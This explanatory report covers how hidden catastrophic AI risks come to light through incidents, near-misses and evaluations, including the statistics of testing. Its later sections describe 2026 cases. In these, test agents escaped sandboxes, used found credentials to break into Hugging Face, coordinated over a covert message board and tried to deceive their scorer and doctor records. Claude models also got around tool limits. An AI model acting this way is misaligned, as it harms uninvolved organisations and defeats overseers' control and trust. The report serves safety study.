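# How hidden catastrophic AI risks are detected: incidents, near-misses and deliberate evaluation

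## What counts as a hidden risk, an incident, a near-miss and an evaluation

A hidden AI risk is a dangerous capability or tendency of an AI system that the people responsible for the system do not know about. Such gaps in knowledge are common because developers train modern AI models on very large amounts of data instead of writing their behaviour line by line. They learn how a model behaves afterwards, by using and testing it. Most of the surprises are small, but a few could end in catastrophe. People discover those when the system causes harm, when it nearly does, or when someone deliberately looks for them.

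Aviation and nuclear power have long had systems for reporting accidents and near-accidents, but the vocabulary for AI is newer and less settled. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. Official texts have since added definitions that differ from one another.

### Catastrophic, and hidden from whom

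The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, provides a usable standard for "catastrophic". Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an "AI disaster" as a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a whole community or society and that may strain or exceed its own capacity to cope. The definition sets no minimum death toll or financial loss. It depends on the affected group's capacity to cope, so a disaster can be local. A catastrophic risk is then the chance of an event on that scale. Because risk depends on severity as well as probability, a dangerous tendency that an AI system rarely shows can still pose a grave risk.

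A risk is hidden if those responsible for the system don't know about it. They are the developer that trained the system and the operator that runs it, which are often the same company during testing. A risk can be hidden from them even if a criminal has already discovered it. A risk that the developer knows about and has accepted is not hidden, however severe it is.

Suppose a company trains a coding agent, an AI model with tools that let it act over many steps without a person approving each one. During training, the agent picks up a habit: when something blocks its way and there is a credential (a password, access key or login token) in a nearby file, it sometimes uses the credential, whether or not anyone gave it permission. It does this in one out of fifty runs in which a credential is within reach, and nobody at the company knows.

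Whether that is catastrophic depends on what the credentials give access to. Using the password to a scratch database would do little harm, but using the credentials for a regional power grid could do a great deal. The habit is the same in both cases, so a small event can teach people about a large danger. A limited event or finding that alerts people in this way is usually called a warning shot.

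### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a system can do when it tries, while a propensity is something it tends to do when it has the choice. The invented agent has the capability to spot a password among thousands of files, work out which service it opens, and log in. A good coding agent needs that skill because people routinely and legitimately give it keys, so the problem is the propensity to use the skill without being asked.

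An agent can have either the skill or the bad habit without the other. If it has only the skill, it is still dangerous, because a thief can order it to break in. If it has the habit but can't log in anywhere, it does no harm yet, but a more skilful successor may well do harm if the developer trains it in the same way.

Capabilities and propensities also require different evidence. One clean success proves that a model has a capability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, since a better prompt, an extra tool or further training might have brought the skill out (testers call this work elicitation). A propensity is a rate, so a single run can't establish it. If a model misbehaves in one run in fifty when a key is in reach, a tester who watches twenty such runs will see no misbehavior about two times out of three.

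Wei and Heim point out that new capabilities may emerge unexpectedly after a system is deployed, so they want reporting to continue once it is in use.

### Three definitions of an incident

Perset and Aranda start from harm. In their definition an AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm of one of four kinds:

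- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard", and it counts near-misses as hazards rather than incidents.

Wei and Heim count a near-miss as an incident, because they define incidents as events that caused harm or could have caused harm but did not. They use "hazard" for a condition of the system itself. The hazard becomes a "situation" once the system meets an outside environment, and the situation leads to a near-miss or a harm event. The two papers therefore use "hazard" differently. Perset and Aranda would apply it to both the invented agent's habit and a failed break-in at a customer's site, while Wei and Heim would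 apply it only to the habit.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), centres on the "SI control incident". It defines this as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits an operator has placed on the task, or the measures that maintain human oversight. Those limits may be explicit or implied. The event counts even if it causes no harm and doesn't affect anyone outside, because the degree of impact matters only for grading severity. A "control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

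"SI" stands for "super intelligence", but for now it means the same as "AI" and implies nothing about how intelligent a system is. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". The order's full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing statutory definition of AI. The order changes no statute and places no duty on private parties, according to Arnold & Porter's law firm note *What’s In A Name?* (2026), but it sets a deadline of late November 2026 for a proposed new legal definition.

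The key word in the agencies' definition is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act as it did. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent reads and obeys it (a prompt injection), the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. They distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, although one event can be both.

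An executive of the security firm Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot. From the victim's side that is a fair complaint, because the records are gone either way. For the purpose of discovering what an agent does of its own accord, the exclusion makes sense. (Weakness to planted commands can be every bit as hidden, but it is a different weakness and needs a different fix.)

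Here is the invented agent at a customer's site, in four versions, under each definition.

| What the agent does | Perset and Aranda | Wei and Heim | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a found password unasked and wipes the billing records | Incident | Incident (harm event) | Control incident |
| Uses a found password unasked, then leaves without reading or changing anything | Hazard | Incident (near-miss) | Control incident |
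| Tries a found password, which turns out to have expired | Hazard | Incident (near-miss) | Probably a control near-miss |
| Obeys an attacker's planted command and wipes the records | Incident | Harm event, but a security matter outside their scope | Not a control incident in itself |

In the first version, the risk comes to light through harm, when billing stops and the customer telephones. In the third, it can come to light through a near-miss. The server refuses the password and logs the attempt, but nobody learns of the risk unless an administrator reads the entry and wonders who was trying to get in. That row includes "probably" because the attempt alone arguably broke an implied rule. The agencies advise organisations to settle their criteria for such cases beforehand.

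The second version is hard to classify because no harm followed, but the agent used access that its operator had meant to block. An incident count that includes such events cannot be compared with one that leaves them out. The labels may also matter in court. In The National Law Review, a lawyer predicts that the federal definitions will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation.

To cover all of these cases, the rest of this report defines an incident as an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a boundary its operator had set, and a near-miss as an event that could have become an incident but did not. The term "control incident" keeps its federal meaning.

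### Evaluations, and where they fall in a model's life

An evaluation is a deliberate test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, run to find a risk before it causes harm. In a capability evaluation of the invented agent, the testers would tell it to find a key and get into a dummy server. In a propensity evaluation, they would see whether it uses a key without being prompted. They give the agent a tedious chore, make the permitted route slow, leave a fake key in a neighbouring folder and do not mention keys. Before any customer uses the agent, they run the chore three hundred times and count the runs in which it uses the key. If it does so one time in fifty, they should see about six such runs.

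The reliability of that count depends on how convincing the bait is. A model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and it may then behave better than it would elsewhere.

Testing can happen at any point in a model's life. During training, developers can test unfinished versions. The model then usually goes into internal use, when the developer's own staff use it for their work. Before release, developers run a more formal round of tests, sometimes with outsiders. Fortune (2026) reported in June on an executive order that lets the US government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Developers often compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which they have said in advance that they will add safeguards or hold back. They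 publish many of the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. After deployment, testing can continue, and developers can also search the stored records of past runs for behaviour that nobody noticed at the time (a transcript review).

Perset and Aranda note that developing an AI system can do harm before the system is in wide use. CISA, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, said the US agencies' guide was particularly for "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards". Testers often switch safeguards off to see everything a model can do, so the version under test may be less restrained than any version customers will use.

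### Five moments and two lags

Time can slip away at five points between the birth of a risk and a response to it. For the invented agent, the dates might run like this:

1. The risk exists. Training ends on March 1, with the habit already in the model.
2. It first shows. On April 10 the agent uses a found password at a customer's site.
3. Someone notices. On May 29 an engineer at the developer comes across the login in a transcript review.
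4. The developer tells the affected party and the public. The customer hears on June 12, everyone else on June 30.
5. Someone acts. On July 3 the developer replaces the model with a retrained one.

The detection lag is the time from the event until the developer learns of it, here 49 days. The notification lag is the time from the event until the affected party hears of it, here 63 days. The developer therefore knew for only the last 14 days of the customer's wait. These numbers are invented but plausible, since the TechRadar piece cites one real case that went undetected for 72 days and another in which notification took 84.

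The order can vary. A customer with good logs may spot the intrusion first and tell the developer. A developer can also notice the event and tell the customer the same day, but then leave the model unrepaired for months. Neither lag would include that delay.

A larger omission is that neither lag includes the 40 days from March 1 to April 10, when the model already had the habit but had not yet shown it at any customer's site. An incident or a near-miss cannot shorten this period, because the period lasts until one of them happens. A test can, provided that somebody reads the results. If the agent takes the fake key on a Monday and nobody opens the logs until the following month, the test has a detection lag too.

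### When the test is the incident

Suppose the testers forget to disconnect their sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off, from the internet. The agent skips the fake key, finds a real one that an unrelated company carelessly left in public code, and logs in to that company's server. This is an evaluation because people set it up to learn about the agent. It is also an incident because the victim is a company that never agreed to take part.

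The agencies' definition covers the case in so many words, since control incidents may occur during evaluation. On the OECD's terms everything hangs on harm. Globaia's *Already Happening*, a catalogue of AI harms that borrows those terms, files the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-hosting company Hugging Face as an incident, because the agents compromised real systems, although it began inside a test. In another case, which Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes, the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs and no resulting harm. That would make them hazards for the OECD, and control incidents for the US agencies wherever the actions were significant. (The testers had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so 10 in 122 is no failure rate for products on sale.)

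Such an event should be listed as both an evaluation and an incident, so that the record shows that there was a victim and that the behaviour appeared before the product shipped. How the risk was detected depends on who noticed it first. It counts as detected by evaluation if a tester sees the login in the transcript, and by incident if the first report comes from the company whose server the agent entered, even though the break-in happened during a test.

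## The argument that testing finds a risk before an incident does

The case for testing is that it can reveal a dangerous habit before the system has acted on it. That holds for a given risk if five premises are true:

1. The risk is in the system before it does harm.
2. Testers can create the conditions under which it shows.
3. They can do so before those conditions arise in ordinary use.
4. They read the result correctly.
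5. Someone acts on it.

If any of these premises is false for some risk, testing will not catch that risk in time. Some premises are much more likely to hold than others. A model's skills and habits come from its training, so they exist before they do harm. Testing early is mostly a matter of scheduling, although developers often use a model internally before formal testing. The hardest part is creating the conditions that would reveal the risk. Interpreting the results is also hard, particularly if the model can recognise a test. Whether anyone acts on the results depends on companies and governments.

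### An early statement

Shevlane, Farquhar and 19 other researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes set out the argument at length in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). Their starting point was that the most advanced models often turn out to have capabilities their developers did not foresee. They wanted developers to test whether a model is capable of extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and whether it has the propensity to cause such harm. They called the propensity tests "alignment evaluations".

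Much of the paper by Shevlane and colleagues is about timing. Before a large training run, developers would study weaker models for early signs of trouble. They would test again at regular intervals during the run, and a bad enough result would be grounds to pause it. They would then release the model gradually, to more people as evidence of its safety built up. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests even before a developer's own engineers used a highly capable model as a coding assistant.

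They also suggested, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it has bad aims of its own. The rule lets a developer act on a capability evaluation alone, without first answering the harder question of what the model tends to do.

Holden Karnofsky later argued for fixing the response in advance through "if-then commitments". Under such a commitment, if a model turns out to have a specified dangerous capability (the tripwire), the developer must have specified safeguards in place, and must delay development or deployment until it does. The commitment is of little use unless somebody tests whether the model has reached the tripwire.

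Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that testing can miss risks. Some capabilities appear only in larger models, so tests of smaller ones give no warning of them. Others go unnoticed in a model that people already use. GPT-3, for example, had been around for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some tasks when prompted to reason step by step. Part of a risk can also come from outside the model, for instance from tools that nobody has built at the time of the test.

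### How many runs it takes

Let p be the chance that a dangerous event happens in any one use of a system, d the chance that anyone notices when it does, and N the number of uses. Each use then leads to a discovery with probability pd. The chance that incidents have brought the risk to light after N uses is

1 − (1 − pd)^N

For a test, let q be the chance that the behaviour shows in one run and n the number of runs. The chance of finding it is

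1 − (1 − q)^n

The test formula has no d because it assumes that testers check every run. If they read only half the transcripts, they should halve q.

When a stray password is within reach, the coding agent from the previous section uses it in one run in 50. Suppose that a password is within reach in one customer job in 200, and that someone notices one break-in in 20. Then the chance of a break-in per job, p, is 1 in 10,000, and the chance of one that someone notices, pd, is 1 in 200,000. Customers would have to run about 600,000 jobs for a 95% chance that someone had noticed a break-in, and by then the agent would have broken in about 60 times. Testers who leave a password within reach in every run need about 150 runs for the same chance of catching the behaviour, and no customer suffers a break-in.

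The average number of break-ins, including the first one noticed, is 1/d, or 20 in this case. This number doesn't depend on p, so a rarer event takes longer to come to light but does just as much damage before it does. For a catastrophe, d is close to 1 because everyone notices, so the risk is discovered after about one event, which is already too many.

Testing has an advantage only if testers can make q much larger than p. Otherwise, ordinary use exposes the risk first because it involves far more queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in a billion queries and people notice it one time in a hundred. At a billion queries a day, users have a 95% chance of exposing it within about 300 days.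 A test of a thousand ordinary queries has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing it.

A clean result also puts an upper limit on how often a system misbehaves. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n runs is (1 − q)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives a q of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 100. A system with a rate just under that limit would still misbehave almost 10,000 times in a million uses.

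Few real figures are available for these formulas. One set comes from *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its records of past cybersecurity tests and found that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the count on his blog as six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, another 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of showing the behaviour, and a 95% chance would take about 70,000 runs. If a better test raised the rate to 1 in 100, about 300 runs would be enough for a 95% chance.

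The rate is only illustrative. BTW Media warned that 141,006 is the number of runs reviewed and can't be used as the denominator of a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, configuration, date and opportunity. The six runs were also not independent, since four of them hit the same organisation. If we count three incidents instead of six runs, the rate halves, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident takes about 141,000 runs, as many as Anthropic reviewed.

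The numbers have also changed since July. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed some transcripts and that the total was now four incidents in seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further case as serious. Seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million, almost 3,000 times lower than the earlier rate. The behaviour is the same, but the wider search included a huge amount of material with no sign of internet access, and a first pass flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts. A rate per run therefore means very little without a description of the runs counted.

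Anthropic then built a test for the behaviour, as advocates of testing recommend. The test was a simulated hacking exercise with a faulty configuration, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%.

| Chance per run | Where the figure comes from | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
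|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 69 million | Seven runs, set against all the transcripts in Anthropic's wider search | About 206 million |
| About 1 in 23,500 | Six runs in the July review | About 70,000 |
| 1 in 100 | Assumed, for a better-aimed test | About 300 |
| About 30% | Purpose-built test, two newer models | 9 |
| About 80% | Purpose-built test, Claude Mythos 5 | 2 |

So a well-aimed test can produce in an afternoon behavior that would almost never appear in ordinary runs. But Anthropic built this test after the incidents. It had not anticipated them in its earlier pre-release tests, because nobody had tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic is also cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world, since the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

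### Behaviour too rare to sample

Sometimes testers can't raise the rate and can't afford the runs. They may still be able to estimate how often the behaviour would occur.

Jones and colleagues rely on the fact that a model's refusal is rarely absolute. If people send the same forbidden question thousands of times, a model that nearly always refuses may answer once. They call the chance that a particular query draws out the behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. Testers can sometimes measure this probability without waiting for the rare answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they can calculate how likely it is to produce a given harmful sentence even if it never does so during testing.

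They then look at the most dangerous queries in the test set. The more queries people send, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be, and Jones and colleagues found that this growth is fairly regular. In an invented example, the top 1% of 1,000 test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6, and the top 0.1% of at least 10^−4. Making the group ten times smaller reduces the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its previous value. If the pattern continues, the exponent for the top query in 10,000 is about 2.67, a probability of roughly 1 in 460. For the top query in 100,000 it is about 1.78, or 1 in 60. So the testers should expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to be risky even though all 1,000 test queries looked safe.

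Formally, they give each query with elicitation probability p a score ψ = −log(−log p). If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, which predicts this shape (a Gumbel tail) for a wide class of distributions. From the extended line they can also estimate the chance that at least one of n different queries, each sent once, draws out the behaviour:

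1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier test formula without the assumption that every run carries the same chance.

The authors tested the method on instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 machine-written queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average miss was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which assumes a log-normal distribution, missed by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the danger, the error that gives a developer false comfort, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their Gumbel method.

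They also gave a model many different standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own data elsewhere. They forecast its highest probability of choosing the bad answer, with an average error of 0.05. The error was 0.14 when no instruction in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is the case a developer would care about.

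That is good enough to be useful, with large caveats. The largest simulated deployment was at most a thousand times the size of the test, far short of billions of queries. The result also depends on later queries resembling the test queries, but real attackers adapt. A multiple-choice answer may not match what a model does when it can act.

The Alignment Research Center would like to estimate the risk of catastrophic outputs without sampling. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical AI engineering assistant that must never propose anything like a doomsday device, and a detector that flags any such proposal. Billions of samples might not contain one, so the researchers look for structure inside the network instead. Suppose the detector fires only when a proposal is extreme in 20 respects at once, and each of those depends on a feature of the network that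 is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, researchers can calculate the chance of catastrophe as (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, without finding a bad input.

A lot hangs on that "if". Were the 20 features always active together, the true chance would be 1 in 100.

In a more general version, the researchers describe a range of inputs as a probability distribution and follow it through the network. At each layer, they approximate the activity with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and calculate how the next layer would change it. They use the distribution at the last layer to estimate the probability that the detector fires.

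So far this is more a research programme than a tool. In its experiments, the Alignment Research Center had not beaten methods based on importance sampling, an established technique that deliberately samples rare cases more often and then corrects for doing so. No one yet knows how to build the detector either. The attraction is that the approach might work on a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test. Such a model would presumably misjudge its situation occasionally, so its chance of doing something terrible would be higher than an honest model's, even if testers never caught it.

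### Whether a smaller incident would come first

Some researchers think that the worst AI risks won't cause a small, survivable incident before a large one. If so, developers have a greater need to find these risks through deliberate testing.

Evan Hubinger, who works on deceptive AI models, has said he expects deception to produce no warning shot by default. He uses the term only for obvious real-world harm by a deployed model, so deception that researchers find in the laboratory would not count. He reasons that a model whose goal is to take over will be able to wait until it can succeed, and so would avoid a failed attempt.

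In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say much the same about AI far more capable than people: "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." Their answer for weaker systems is "Maybe", but they expect any warnings to be unclear and think people would draw the wrong lesson. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might speed up and say that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

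The reply is that models are unlikely to become patient and skilful deceivers in one step, so models that deceive people clumsily and for small stakes should appear before any that can plan a takeover and hide the plan. One researcher who argued this against Hubinger gave a 95% chance of minor warning shots with some actual damage, such as a personal assistant that falsely claims not to know how to use a scheduling tool. The same researcher gave a 90% chance of something on the level of embezzlement, 60% of a major event with a lot of damage, and 20% of a failed attempt to take over the world. These figures assume that capabilities grow without a sudden jump, and that nobody has solved the problem by the time such systems do a significant amount of work.

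Neither side thinks a failed takeover is likely. They disagree about whether models will start to deceive people before they are good at it.

The incidents of 2026 are only partly relevant to this argument. When Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the exercise each model had been given. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had, for instance, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and had used URL shorteners to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Recklessness does therefore produce weak warning shots, but these incidents do not affect Hubinger's claim about deception, because a model that hid its aims well would not leave such evidence.

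If he is right, p stays near zero until it is too late, and waiting for incidents won't reveal the risk in time. But a model that holds off long enough to avoid incidents would also behave well in a test. His view supports looking inside the model, or estimating the tail, much more than counting bad runs. Dormant capabilities are easier to detect. If a model could help design a weapon and nobody has yet asked it to, there will be no incident to learn from, but testers can ask it to.

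### Risks that nobody thought to test for

The most serious objection to relying on tests is that testers have to think of the risk first. If a test leaves out the conditions that trigger a behaviour, no number of runs will reveal it. But users do things with a system that its developer never imagined, and reports of what went wrong can reveal risks that nobody had thought of.

This is a large part of the case for incident reporting. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a system for reporting harms that occur after release. They argue that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, and that understanding harms in practice becomes more important as more people adopt the technology. Shevlane and colleagues concede the underlying point, listing "unknown threat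 models" among the limits of evaluation. Anthropic's experience illustrates it, since its staff worked out which test they needed by reading about break-ins that had already happened.

People can foresee some harms before they happen. Bommasani and colleagues note that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. But the comparison makes AI seem more predictable than it is. Physicists can calculate what a bomb will do, while there is no comparable theory of what a large model will do in a new setting.

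Other industries have methods for finding risks that nobody has listed, and Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, review several that AI developers could borrow. In scenario analysis, people work forward from imagined futures and look for the dangers in each. In the fishbone method they work backward from a harm, asking again and again how it might occur. Take "our model breaks into a stranger's server during a test". How might that occur? The test environment might be connected to the internet by mistake. Why would the model attack a real server? Because the instructions say that everything it can reach is simulated. A few more questions of this kind would lead to something close to the test that Anthropic lacked. (That is easy to say afterwards, and Koessler and Schuett themselves don't think these techniques are sufficient.)

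A better answer is that an unforeseen risk has to surprise people only once, because developers can then turn the incident into a test and run it on every later model, as Anthropic now does before release. Its tests showed, without another break-in, that its two newer models still misbehave in this way, though less often.

That works as long as the first surprise is small. It does not help with a risk that nobody has imagined and that first appears as a disaster. For such a risk, developers have only methods for imagining risks in advance, and these are weak. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

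## The agent incidents of 2026: who noticed them, and after how long

Between January and July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Neither developer noticed at the time. OpenAI learned of its largest case after nine days, and Anthropic learned of its oldest after at least six months. The evidence was already in stored logs, and people usually checked them because of another incident, sometimes at another company.

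### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. It became a target because of ExploitGym, a set of exercises that test whether an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the exercises in July on several models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. As testers often do, it ran them without the safeguards that block hacking in its products. Each agent had its own sandbox with no internet connection, but they all shared one internal server from which they could download software packages.

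The agents exploited a flaw in that server and reached the internet on July 8, according to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26. On July 10 an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and passed them on to the other agents. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, an agent got Hugging Face's systems to reveal credentials for the company's live infrastructure. By that afternoon agents were running their own commands there, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several internal clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

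Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It uses language models to sort the alerts from its security tools, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, explains that a combination of those alerts exposed the intrusion. Its staff cut off the agents' access on July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes the longer account Hugging Face released on July 27, puts the last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on July 13. Hugging Face therefore shut the agents out less than 58 hours after the first leak.

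Hugging Face might have reacted sooner. Several of its security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody prioritized them highly enough or connected them in time. The worst of the attack also happened over a weekend. One of the fixes the company announced was a system that pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Even then, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were. It could tell from the thousands of rapid actions that an AI system was at work, and it guessed that the system was either a commercial model with its restrictions broken or a freely downloadable one. Neither company yet knew that the agents were OpenAI's when OpenAI got in touch on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.

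OpenAI found out about the Hugging Face break-in because of a different attack. On July 19 a security tool flagged agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure during a later test run. Staff investigating the alert found an outside account where agents had been storing files, some of which contained Hugging Face credentials. On July 20 they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in, and its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on July 21.

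Counted from July 11, the detection lag and the notification lag were both nine days. For the last seven of those days, Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it but not who. OpenAI says that the activity behind the July 19 alert played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. So if the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI would not have had that alert to investigate. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack from the server name, but it had not done so after a week.

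### What OpenAI had already seen

The agents had been practising for two months. OpenAI's report gives these dates:

- On May 8 an agent in a training run couldn't finish a spreadsheet task without files from the internet. It tried to reach them through the package server and failed.
- On May 12 another agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and began to answer them.
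- By May 26 agents had succeeded in reaching the internet through the server. Around the same time an OpenAI team saw an agent using the notes and saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- On June 26 agents gained administrator control of the server. A security alert the next day led staff to the ExploitGym agents, and they saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
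- On July 4 the agents' heavy use made the server crash. On July 5 staff discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and began to replace it. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7, and by the early hours of July 8 agents were back on the internet.

People at OpenAI saw part of the problem 46, 14 and 6 days before the agents entered Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

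This makes it hard to decide when "the developer learned of it". On June 27 the on-call staff knew that agents were passing each other messages through a server they had repurposed. OpenAI writes that even in early July the significance of this was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Some employees had therefore seen signs of the risk, but nobody who would have stopped the tests had recognized it. A detection lag measured to the first employee who sees something odd would be close to zero here, and would be a poor measure of how long the danger lasted.

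The repair on July 5 and 6 also addressed the server when the agents needed to change. Staff removed the shared password, blocked the weak points they had found and reported the flaw to the server's maker. These steps were sensible for a faulty server, but they didn't change the agents, which found another flaw. Some of the agents came from a model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet route were available, so the model had already had the chance to learn from them.

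When OpenAI later searched the records of that model's training, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more frequent over part of one training run. Unauthorised messages between agents had not become more frequent overall, but the serious ones, in which agents shared data they should not have shared, had risen sharply. In some cases the training process had rewarded such behaviour. For instance, an agent that had to recreate a hidden piece of software found a way to copy the original and received a good score for it. OpenAI had all of these records before July. It says that the monitoring it has since set up would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI built this monitoring after it knew what to look for.

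### What the agents were after

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI for six days with more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. A transcript contains the agent's actions, their results, and usually the reasoning the model wrote along the way, called its chain of thought.

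OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

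Many of the exercises were unintentionally impossible, because the weakness that the agent was supposed to exploit could not be exploited. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. An agent proves success in ExploitGym by submitting a secret string, the "flag". Greenblatt (2026) recounts that within four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise without solving it.

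But the agents expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject an improperly obtained flag, so hundreds of them tried to deceive it. Some tried to swap the target program for an easier one, and others tried to doctor their own records. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents with little budget left ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores, to collect information for the rest. Agents also looked on Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked.

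The agents were trying to evade a transcript check that, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI never built into its version of the test. An agent could therefore have submitted its improper flag on the first evening and passed.

The three accounts of the motive differ slightly. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's view that the agent had inferred that the site might hold the solutions, and that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation. OpenAI also describes the models as trying to find or steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents were aiming more at the scorer than at the answers, since many had already concluded that their exercise had no answer. Their account is the most convincing because they read the agents' reasoning at length, while Hugging Face had to infer the purpose from the actions.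 It also fits the agents' early success in producing flags. According to noze's summary, the agents did reach five datasets of solutions, but that doesn't show that solutions were their main aim.

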